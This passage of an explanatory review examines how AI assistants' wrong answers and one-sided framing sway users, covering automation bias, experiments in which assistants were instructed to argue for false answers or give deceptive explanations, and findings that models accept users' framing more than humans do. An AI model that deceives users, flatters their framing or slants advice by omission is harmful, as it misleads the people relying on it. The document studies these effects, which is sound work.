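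Either way, the number applies to unusual summaries, because the researchers had looked for cases of extreme reframing, such as a clearly negative review that a model had turned into a positive one. UC San Diego reports that only 26.5% of summaries changed the tone of the original at all, so a typical summary should influence a shopper much less. A summary that turns complaints into praise also misreports the review, which goes beyond framing the same facts more kindly. The study does have an advantage over the writing and search experiments, since the slant came from the models and not from a researcher's instruction. However, participants only stated their intentions and didn't spend any money.

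Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, used text closer to what shoppers see. They took product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries from Amazon for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and asked 278 people whether they would buy each product for a friend. Participants first saw the description, then either the summary or the reviews, chosen at random, and then the other. They rated the product after each step.

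The researchers produced positive and negative summaries by reversing the claims in existing ones while keeping the sentence structure. In the camera's positive summary, the autofocus is fast and customers praise the battery life, while in the negative version the autofocus is slow and the battery life is lacking. Ratings moved in the direction of the summary, and moved more when it was negative. But a sensible shopper would also change their rating on learning that a camera focuses slowly, so this part of the experiment concerns facts rather than framing.

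Wang and colleagues found that the order of the summary and the reviews mattered more than anything else they varied. By the final rating, everyone had seen a description, a summary and reviews, so any effect of order came from presentation. A summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even in some cases where the summary had influenced them more.

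This effect of position looks much stronger than the one in the search experiment. The procedure may explain part of the difference. Participants had to give a rating after the first source, and people tend to stay near a rating they have just given. People shopping on Amazon or glancing at search results don't have to do that. The search experiment also had a larger sample and a more natural task, which are both reasons to favor its smaller estimate.

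### Why success at persuasion is a different matter

AI systems can change people's minds when instructed to, but this doesn't show that framing causes the change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade members of the public on UK policy questions in text conversations. The people included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. But the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade by providing information, and the systems' replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received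 extra coaching. The advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more claims more quickly, whereas an experiment on framing has to hold the amount of information constant. A weak performance in such a contest wouldn't show that an assistant's frames are harmless either, because an assistant that has no instruction to persuade, and would lose any debate on the subject, can still leave the lost wages out of its answer to the student.

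## Why do people accept an assistant's answer without checking it?

If an assistant leaves out the lost wages, a student could still think of them, but research on automation suggests that people often stop looking once a machine has given them a plausible answer. Psychologists described this habit in pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in people who use chat assistants, mostly by planting errors in the answers.

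### From cockpit alerts to chat answers

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots use automated aids, introduced the idea of automation bias and divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice. In one simulator study, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire alert, although their other instruments showed no sign of fire. People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not alert them to it.

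Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its instructions even when gauges that were always accurate contradicted them.

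In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such mistakes in terms of attention. When an aid is usually right, checking the raw instruments rarely reveals an error, so busy people give their attention to other tasks. They may even look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. That training was in using automated systems, so their conclusion does not settle whether a logic course would help.

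In medicine, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012. They pooled the studies they could compare and estimated that clinicians were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a decision-support system gave them wrong advice than when they had no system. For example, if clinicians would misjudge 20 cases in 100 by themselves, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

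Users may be less likely to check a chat assistant's answer than the output of these older aids, because the assistant gives reasons for its answer and users have to find a second source themselves. A pilot gets no argument with a cockpit alert and can compare it with gauges already in view. Many plans for using AI in health care still depend on a person reviewing the output, though a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

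### Two measures of acceptance

The simplest measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept, but it depends on which cases the researcher counts. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide for each problem whether to consult an assistant. In their first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer ready, and they adopted the wrong answer in 79.8% of those consultations. They therefore adopted it on about 42% of all such problems (0.528 × 0.798).

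Some people would have given the wrong answer without any advice, so researchers need a baseline. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two answers and say how confident they were, then had an assistant argue for the other answer. The researchers estimated the probability of switching by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence from 0 to 1. That is 40% for someone who is 20% confident and 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident, so a 40% switching rate would be far above chance only among the more confident people.

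For numerical judgments, researchers often use the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the student first puts the chance of a good exam result at 40%, the assistant's estimate is 60%, and the student settles on 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the student has moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure requires an initial answer and is undefined when the advice matches that answer.

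A high weight can be justified. If the true chance is 60%, the student should have moved further. Such measures also leave out much of what matters in practice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies of AI in clinics often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians, because they focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

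### When hidden instructions make the assistant wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven problems in a university laboratory. 121 of them worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. People could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer.

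The table includes the third experiment, in which some participants could earn money for right answers and learned after each problem whether they were right. The figures are the percentages of problems people solved, including problems on which they had the assistant but didn't consult it.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
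| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, compared with working alone, people's accuracy was 25.2 points higher when the assistant was right and 14.3 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted the assistant adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers, but the 14.3-point loss is a better measure of harm because many people working alone choose the same tempting wrong answer. Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had access to it solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than people who worked alone.

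People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% among people who worked alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the assistant gave them more wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to how often the assistant had been wrong.

The second experiment added time pressure. All 485 participants had the assistant for every problem but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the time limit, people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With unlimited time, they solved 20.4% when it was wrong.

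Among people who consulted the assistant, bad advice was followed about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). The researchers counted unfinished problems as wrong, so some of the accuracy lost under the time limit may come from people who ran out of time. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, they found that time pressure made people more likely to adopt a wrong answer than to reject it and find the right one, although the estimate was imprecise.

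The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Some participants received feedback and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. But they also did much better without the assistant. When the assistant was wrong, their accuracy was 18.7 points lower than without it, compared with 11.7 points lower for the others. This comparison is rough because accuracy without the assistant was measured on only one problem per person, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback removed the harm.

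Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". When people consulted an assistant that was wrong, they gave its answer as their own in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. They infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave, but some of those people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, and others may already have had the tempting answer in mind and consulted the assistant to confirm it. The experiments show that people often fail to catch the assistant's errors, but they don't measure how often people accept an answer without thinking about it.

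### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

The third experiment combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. Jones and colleagues studied feedback separately. Their participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an assistant in text conversations of up to five minutes. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things.

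In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed their answer. The last of the four experiments had no group whose assistant had been wrong every time.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
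|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants learned the right answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants learned the right answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. Experiments 1 and 2 tested different students at different times, so the groups may have differed in ways other than feedback. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and found the same pattern. Among the students without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more people than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

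The figures in the third experiment are lower because the test was harder. For the last conversation, the researchers chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Experiments 1 and 2 used questions on which people were unsure (their average confidence was just over 20%), so about 40% would have switched by chance.

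That baseline makes the 61% in the first experiment less dramatic, but still hard to defend. With two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the opposite answer. These students had just learned four times in a row that the assistant was wrong, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 afterward. Their instructions had also included a warning that the assistant might be wrong and a request to think critically. Knowing that a source is unreliable evidently doesn't stop people from being persuaded by a good-sounding explanation in the next conversation.

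The assistant's explanation seems to matter. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer without reasons, which changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. People also trusted the assistant from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while human advisors persuaded 50%. A record of right answers did little to raise the model's influence, so Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems begins high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

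People sometimes notice false claims even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded 53% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for one that was always right. This resistance did not carry over to the fifth conversation. Participants seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

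The experiments may exaggerate how easily people give in. Nobody earned anything for being right, the sessions were short, and few people have a personal stake in a physics puzzle. In both this project and Shaw and Nave's, people with a higher need for cognition resisted somewhat better. But the experiments also gave users an unusual advantage, because they came with an answer key, which real assistants rarely do. Someone who follows career or diet advice may wait years for a result, which will also depend on many other things.

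### Do trained professionals check more?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial of whether professionals accept AI errors in their own field even after learning about the weaknesses of AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

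Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it would average about 28 points per flawed case.

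According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. They did so by choice and had other medical resources available, so they could have checked the errors they accepted.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. With only 22 physicians in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

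People may defer to an assistant partly because they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians.

### When accepting the answer is reasonable

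Accepting an answer unchecked can also be sensible. If an assistant answers 90% of a certain type of question correctly and a user answers 60%, the user will get more answers right by always accepting the assistant's answer than by ignoring it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

Checking can improve on this. If the user's checks correct half of the assistant's ten errors, the result rises to 95. But that assumes the user never rejects a right answer by mistake. If c is the share of errors that the user corrects and r is the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects, the number right out of 100 is

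> 90 + 10c − 90r

With c = 0.5 and r = 0, this gives 95. The gain disappears when 90r reaches 5, at an r of about 5.6%. A user who catches half of all errors but rejects more than about one in 18 right answers would do better not to check.

People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment would not have passed this test. After consulting the assistant, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If they rejected answers at those rates from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would get at most 90 + 2.0 − 6.6 = 85.4 right answers out of 100, fewer than the 90 they would get by always accepting. With an assistant that is right only half the time, as theirs was, the same rates would raise the number of right answers from 50 to as much as 56. This is only an illustration, since people would probably reject fewer answers from a better assistant, but it shows that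 advice to "always check" can lead to fewer right answers when the checker is much weaker than the assistant.

Checks also take time. In the example, 100 checks correct five errors, or one for every 20 checks. At three minutes per check, each corrected error takes an hour. That would be a good use of time if the student were deciding whether to quit a job, but not if they were settling a bet about a film.

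Some evidence from medicine suggests that people defer too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to a language model diagnosed written cases no better, within the margin of error, than physicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. The study used an older model, and written cases leave out questioning and examining a patient. Medical Economics describes a later argument, from an essay in the journal JAMA, that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI working together.

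However, the argument depends on the user knowing how reliable the assistant is on the question being asked. An average of 90% could combine near-perfect answers on common questions with poor ones on unusual questions, and a user who knows little about a subject will struggle to tell which is which. The trust that Jones and colleagues observed was high before the assistant had a record and persisted through four errors when nobody pointed them out, so it wasn't based on that record. People may have brought it from good experiences with other chatbots, which would make it reasonable at first but not after the fourth wrong answer. Relying on an assistant may also weaken the user's own skills over time. Shaw and Nave cite research on physicians who used AI during endoscopies and then performed worse without it. A user who stops practicing may drop below the original 60% and become less able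 to catch the remaining errors.

### Why a frame is harder to catch than an error

All of these experiments measured how far people followed planted wrong answers, so they mainly tested errors of commission. A framed answer is more likely to lead to something like an error of omission. The student doesn't weigh the lost wages because the assistant didn't mention them, just as the students at the simulated instruments missed events that their aid didn't announce. The experiments with language models provide much less evidence about this kind of mistake, which is probably harder to avoid.

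People often start checking when an answer conflicts with what they already know. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and found that this protection depended on confidence. Among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points less persuasive when it argued for a falsehood than when it argued for the truth. Among people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Someone who knows the subject well can notice a false claim, but may find nothing to object to in a one-sided answer whose statements are all true.

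Checking the statements may even strengthen the frame. If the student looks up the 60% chance of a good result and finds that it is correct, the answer will seem more trustworthy, although the student hasn't examined the choice to mention success and leave out failure. The calculation in favor of deference has a similar gap, because an assistant's accuracy on questions with correct answers doesn't measure how it selects considerations for a decision. It can be right on 90% of those questions and still present a decision about a job one-sidedly.

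Researchers also have trouble identifying misleading truths. Jones and colleagues labeled the tactics that advisors used in the conversations, and their raters agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with a median of 0.62 for the other categories. Conversations with misleading statements were more likely to change a person's mind, even after the researchers accounted for other tactics. But the advisors were free to lie and usually did, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. The experiments therefore can't show how well a misleading answer works when everything in it is true.

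Only feedback reliably taught people to distrust a bad assistant, and users may never get feedback on how an answer was framed. If quitting has a 60% chance of leading to a good exam result, about 40 in every 100 students who quit will be disappointed, whether the assistant mentioned the 60% chance of a good result or the 40% chance of a bad one. A student therefore can't tell from the result alone whether the answer was slanted. The student also never finds out what would have happened without quitting.

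The student may still discover the omitted fact, since the wages will be missing from their bank account the next month. But they would learn something about the assistant only if they remembered that its answer had left out the wages and saw that as a fault in the answer, not just their own oversight. Participants in the experiments without feedback had an easier inference to make, because they had rejected some of the assistant's claims as wrong only minutes earlier, yet they kept trusting it.

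## What can a logical check of an answer catch, and what does it miss?

Users rarely get feedback on an answer's frame, but they do have the answer itself, and a logic course teaches a way to examine it. The reader lists the reasons as numbered premises, writes the conclusion underneath, and asks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the student asks about quitting the part-time job, and the assistant replies:

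> Quitting would give you enough time to prepare, and you won't pass without enough time. So you should quit.

Written out, the argument is:

> 1. If you quit, you will have enough time to prepare.
> 2. You will pass only if you have enough time to prepare.
> 3. Therefore you should quit.

### An invalid step and a false premise

This argument is invalid. The student might also find enough time by swapping two shifts with a colleague, in which case both premises would be true and there would be no need to quit. There is another gap, because the premises are about what will happen and the conclusion is about what to do. A student could be certain that only quitting would lead to a pass and still keep the job because the family needs the wages. Closing both gaps takes stronger premises:

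> 1. You will have enough time to prepare only if you quit.
> 2. You will pass only if you have enough time to prepare.
> 3. You should do whatever passing requires.
> 4. Therefore you should quit.

This version is valid, and writing it out reveals two unstated assumptions: that there is no other way to find the time, and that passing is worth any sacrifice. Logic can't settle whether either is true, and the argument is still valid if premise 1 is false. The student has to look at the work schedule to judge premise 1, and premise 3 depends on what the student values.

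The verdict also depends on who writes out the argument, because people leave out premises they consider obvious and a charitable reader fills them in. Any invalid argument becomes valid if the reader adds the premise "If the other premises are true, so is the conclusion." An argument may therefore be judged invalid because the reader was uncharitable, or valid only because the reader supplied what the assistant left out. The added premises are usually more informative than the verdict.

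### True premises chosen from one side

Most advice doesn't claim to prove its conclusion. An assistant is more likely to offer something like this:

> 1. Quitting would free twenty hours a week for study.
> 2. Of the students who quit a job to prepare for this exam, 60% get a good result.
> 3. So quitting is probably the right choice for you.

Even if both premises are true, the argument is invalid because they don't guarantee the conclusion. But a careful answer that also covered the lost wages, the student's savings and the chance of passing without quitting would be invalid too, since no list of facts like these guarantees that a decision is right. Validity is the wrong standard here because balanced and one-sided advice both fail it.

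A deductively valid argument stays valid however many premises we add, because the original ones still guarantee the conclusion. In non-deductive reasoning, though, another true premise can weaken or reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose 60 of 100 students who quit their jobs got a good result. Only 4 of the 20 who had no savings and had to look for new work while preparing got a good result, compared with 56 of the other 80.

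> chance of a good result, given quitting = 60/100 = 60%
> chance of a good result, given quitting and no savings = 4/20 = 20%

Both figures are correct, but if the student has no savings, the assistant's 60% is a poor guide and 20% is a much better one.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who developed a logic of probability in the 1940s, gave a rule for choosing between such figures. Under his requirement of total evidence, people who apply inductive reasoning to a real situation must use all the relevant evidence available to them. Because this rule is about how to use probabilities, a person can break it without making any mistake in the calculation, and a line-by-line check will miss the problem. The reader has to ask which true facts are missing, and the answer may give no hint of them.

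The student can partly meet Carnap's requirement by adding facts the assistant doesn't have, such as how much they have saved. But they can't add a fact they don't know, such as a second exam date six months later. An omission matters only if the missing fact would change the conclusion.

An assistant can even make a one-sided answer sound by concluding less:

> 1. Quitting would free twenty hours a week for study.
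> 2. Extra study time is a reason to quit.
> 3. Therefore there is at least one reason to quit.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows. But a student who asked for advice will probably take the argument as a recommendation to leave, even though there may be several stronger reasons to stay.

### Presuppositions and equivalent wordings

A presupposition can pass the check even when the reader rejects the premise that contains it. Suppose the assistant's reasons are now:

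> 1. Your job is the reason you are falling behind.
> 2. You should give up whatever is making you fall behind.
> 3. Therefore you should give up your job.

This argument is valid, so a careful reader would check the premises next. The student might object to the first one by saying, "No, my job isn't the reason I'm falling behind." That reply still accepts that the student is falling behind, which may be untrue. Linguists use negation in this way to identify presuppositions, which are claims that both a sentence and its denial take for granted.

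A written reconstruction exposes the presupposition only if the reader divides the sentence finely enough. The simplest symbolic logic uses a single letter for all of premise 1, which hides the presupposition. Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases like "the reason you are falling behind" would split the premise into three claims: there is a reason you are falling behind, there is only one, and it is your job. P. F. Strawson objected that speakers take the existence of such a thing for granted and don't assert it. On his view, if the student isn't behind, the premise is neither true nor false. Russell's version is more practical for checking advice because it states the hidden claim separately, so the reader can reject it. But a student already anxious about falling behind may not think to question it.

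An equivalence frame is harder to find because nothing in the argument is false or hidden:

> 1. Quitting has a 60% chance of leading to a good result.
> 2. You should choose a plan if it is more likely than not to lead to a good result.
> 3. Therefore you should quit.

The student may doubt premise 2, but those doubts have nothing to do with the frame. Premise 1 could instead give the 40% chance of no good result, and the argument would still be valid. To expose the frame, the student has to write out that version and notice whether quitting now seems less attractive. Logic allows this rewording, but checking the argument's validity wouldn't lead the student to try it. Countless other equivalents, such as "three chances in five", would make no difference, so the student has to know to look for the one that names the opposite outcome.

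### Do people notice invalid explanations?

Users may notice when a reason in an assistant's answer fails to support its conclusion, even though few will number the premises. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people in the United States in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), and could change each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict on the headline. About half the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers called these deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while 300 also saw an explanation, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

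GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The deceptive explanation was that the organization had announced a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". Even if the tour had been real, the headline wouldn't follow from it.

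To judge whether each explanation was valid, the researchers independently identified the premises, conclusions and inferences in the headlines and explanations, then discussed disagreements as a group. They counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and as invalid if the verdict's truth was independent of it. These definitions leave out explanations that make a verdict more likely without guaranteeing it, although most reasons for believing a news story are of that kind. The researchers then discarded explanations at random until about as many were valid as invalid. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

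Danry and colleagues report that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). They found no such difference for true headlines. The table shows the average belief ratings implied by their published coefficients.

| Explanation | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and valid | 1.66 | 3.70 |
| Honest and invalid | 1.78 | 3.72 |
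| Deceptive and valid | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Deceptive and invalid | 2.35 | 2.46 |

Readers believed false headlines 0.23 points less when a deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. The reported −0.35 is the difference between this drop and the 0.12-point rise that invalidity produced for honest explanations. Readers still believed false headlines 0.57 points more after an invalid deceptive explanation than after an invalid honest one, so bad reasoning could still mislead them.

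On true headlines, valid and invalid deceptive explanations did almost equal damage. The difference in validity's effect between true and false headlines could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so this doesn't establish that validity matters only for false ones. In a parallel test with 610 people and trivia statements, the researchers again found no significant effect of validity.

The result for false headlines is also less certain than its p-value makes it look. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were for different headlines, which may have differed in other ways. The paper says this analysis covers only people who saw explanations, which would be about 6,000 ratings, but its results table lists all 11,780. The estimate may therefore include ratings from people who never saw the explanations the researchers had coded.

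Danry and colleagues conclude that schools and designers should teach people to recognize invalid arguments. This is an inference, because their experiment compared explanations and didn't train anyone. Participants didn't judge validity either, so they may have rejected some invalid explanations because these seemed off topic. The researchers also found no clear sign that people with higher cognitive reflection were better at resisting deceptive explanations. If people do find invalid explanations less convincing, a validity check would expose the lies that already persuade them less, and a reader who relied on it could still be misled by valid arguments from false premises. Newer models write more coherently than GPT-3, so obvious gaps in reasoning may now be a less useful warning sign.

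### Is it an error to respond to equivalent frames?

The 60% and 40% versions of the student's odds are logically equivalent. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logical equivalence is the wrong test of whether it is irrational to react differently to two wordings. They propose information equivalence instead, which requires that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of wording.

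The argument depends on the difference between a fact and someone's statement of it. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are equivalent, but "she said it was half full" and "she said it was half empty" are not. If speakers tend to use one wording in certain circumstances, then hearing that wording is evidence of those circumstances, and a listener who ignores it loses information.

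Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes several experiments on how speakers choose a description. In one, people rolled a weighted die six times and described the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people described the outcome in terms of black if black was the rare color on the die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. So people tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would expect.

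Listeners seem to pick up on this. In another experiment, researchers asked people with one full glass of water and one empty one to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started out full. *On glasses half full or half empty* connects this kind of information with default implicatures, which are things a listener normally takes a speaker to mean beyond the sentence's literal content. A test of validity covers only the literal content, so it misses this information.

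The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an adviser describes a plan by its chance of success 80% of the time when it works better than most plans, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The rest of the time the adviser mentions the chance of failure. If the student starts out thinking that the plan is equally likely to be better than most or not, the wording should change that estimate:

> after success wording: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%
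> after failure wording: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

Preferring the plan after hearing about success is then a reasonable response to evidence. The same applies to patients who are more willing to accept a treatment when they hear that 80% survive than when they hear that 20% die. If the doctor chooses to talk about deaths, a patient who doesn't know the usual death rate can reasonably suspect that it is below 20%.

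The case is weaker for the disease problem, where Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether the wording conveys enough relevant information. In an unpublished experiment, they gave people a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. The certain program was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If the two preferences are equally common, the chance that a speaker prefers the certain program is about 63% when they say "saved" and about 27% when they say "die". That is useful evidence, but it seems too weak to justify a 50-point reversal among students who had no reason to defer to whoever wrote the questionnaire. Most speakers also described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do.

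Even when a wording carries information, people may be reacting to something else. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the two main explanations for why people rate ground beef more highly when it is called "75% lean" than when it is called "25% fat". One is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, which would be a bias. The other is that listeners infer from the wording that beef is usually less lean than that. Both could be true, so evidence that people can draw the inference doesn't show that it accounts for the whole shift.

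The inference also depends on the speaker's motives. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers stopped choosing frames according to reference points, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. People can adjust in the same way when they know that a seller wants their money, but users of an assistant often can't, because they may not know that the operator has an interest in the answer.

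The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends a different kind of framing effect. Decision theorists generally accept extensionality, the principle that how we describe an outcome shouldn't affect how much we value it. Bermúdez rejects this for some complex decisions. His example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, though he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be rational when no single description captures all the values at stake.

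The student might likewise prefer "investing in my future" to keeping the job, and keeping the job to "leaving my parents to pay my rent", while knowing that both phrases describe quitting. The phrases draw attention to different considerations, so this is closer to an emphasis frame than to the 60% and 40% versions. Bermúdez doesn't extend his defence to the classic experiments, in which people usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent and give up their conflicting preferences once someone points it out.

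Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On this view, the student faces an ordinary trade-off between an aspect of quitting they like and one they dislike. Another way to keep extensionality is to treat the frame as part of what a person chooses, so that "quitting as an investment" and "quitting as a burden on my parents" count as different options. The trade-off reading seems simpler here, because the student will either quit or stay, and quitting would have both consequences. Bermúdez and his critics agree that a good decision takes both aspects into account, and that is the point that matters for judging advice.

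### When the assistant repeats the user's own words

Neither defence works well when an assistant copies the user's wording. A human adviser's choice to talk about success or failure is informative because it depends on what the adviser knows. An assistant that talks about failure whenever the user does is just as likely to do so for a good plan as for a bad one, so in the adviser example the student's estimate should stay at 50%. A student who becomes more pessimistic after reading the assistant's answer is treating their own choice of words as someone else's opinion.

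The leakage argument can still justify cautious advice to a user whose wording reveals a worry about failure. But that caution reflects the user's mood and gives them no new information about the exam. If the user copied the failure rate from a leaflet, the wording might reveal something about the leaflet's author, but the user had that information before consulting the assistant.

An assistant's repetition of a user's wording would more strongly suggest that the wording was fair if the assistant regularly corrected misleading questions. In the ELEPHANT test, models accepted users' framing much more often than humans did, so there is little reason to expect such corrections, and a model's acceptance is weaker evidence than a human's that the framing is fair. The leakage defence might apply when an assistant chooses its own words in reply to a neutral question, but Sher and McKenzie studied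 human speakers, and a model may not choose its wording for the same reasons.

Bermúdez's defence fails for a different reason. It covers only people who hold both descriptions in mind and know they refer to the same thing. A student who asks about "investing in my future" and gets an answer in the same terms has only one description, and may never consider who will pay the rent.

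## Are people with weaker reasoning skills moved more?

A student who asks about "investing in my future" could still think of the unpaid rent without help. Sharper or more careful thinkers might do so more often, so an assistant's framing might move them less. Psychologists have tested this idea with several traits, and the results depend on the trait. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and numeracy is skill with numbers such as percentages. Cognitive reflection and need for cognition have more to do with willingness to think a question through. Many experiments also record people's knowledge of the topic and trust in AI. Trust predicts susceptibility at least as well as any reasoning skill does.

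### Traits measured in experiments with AI

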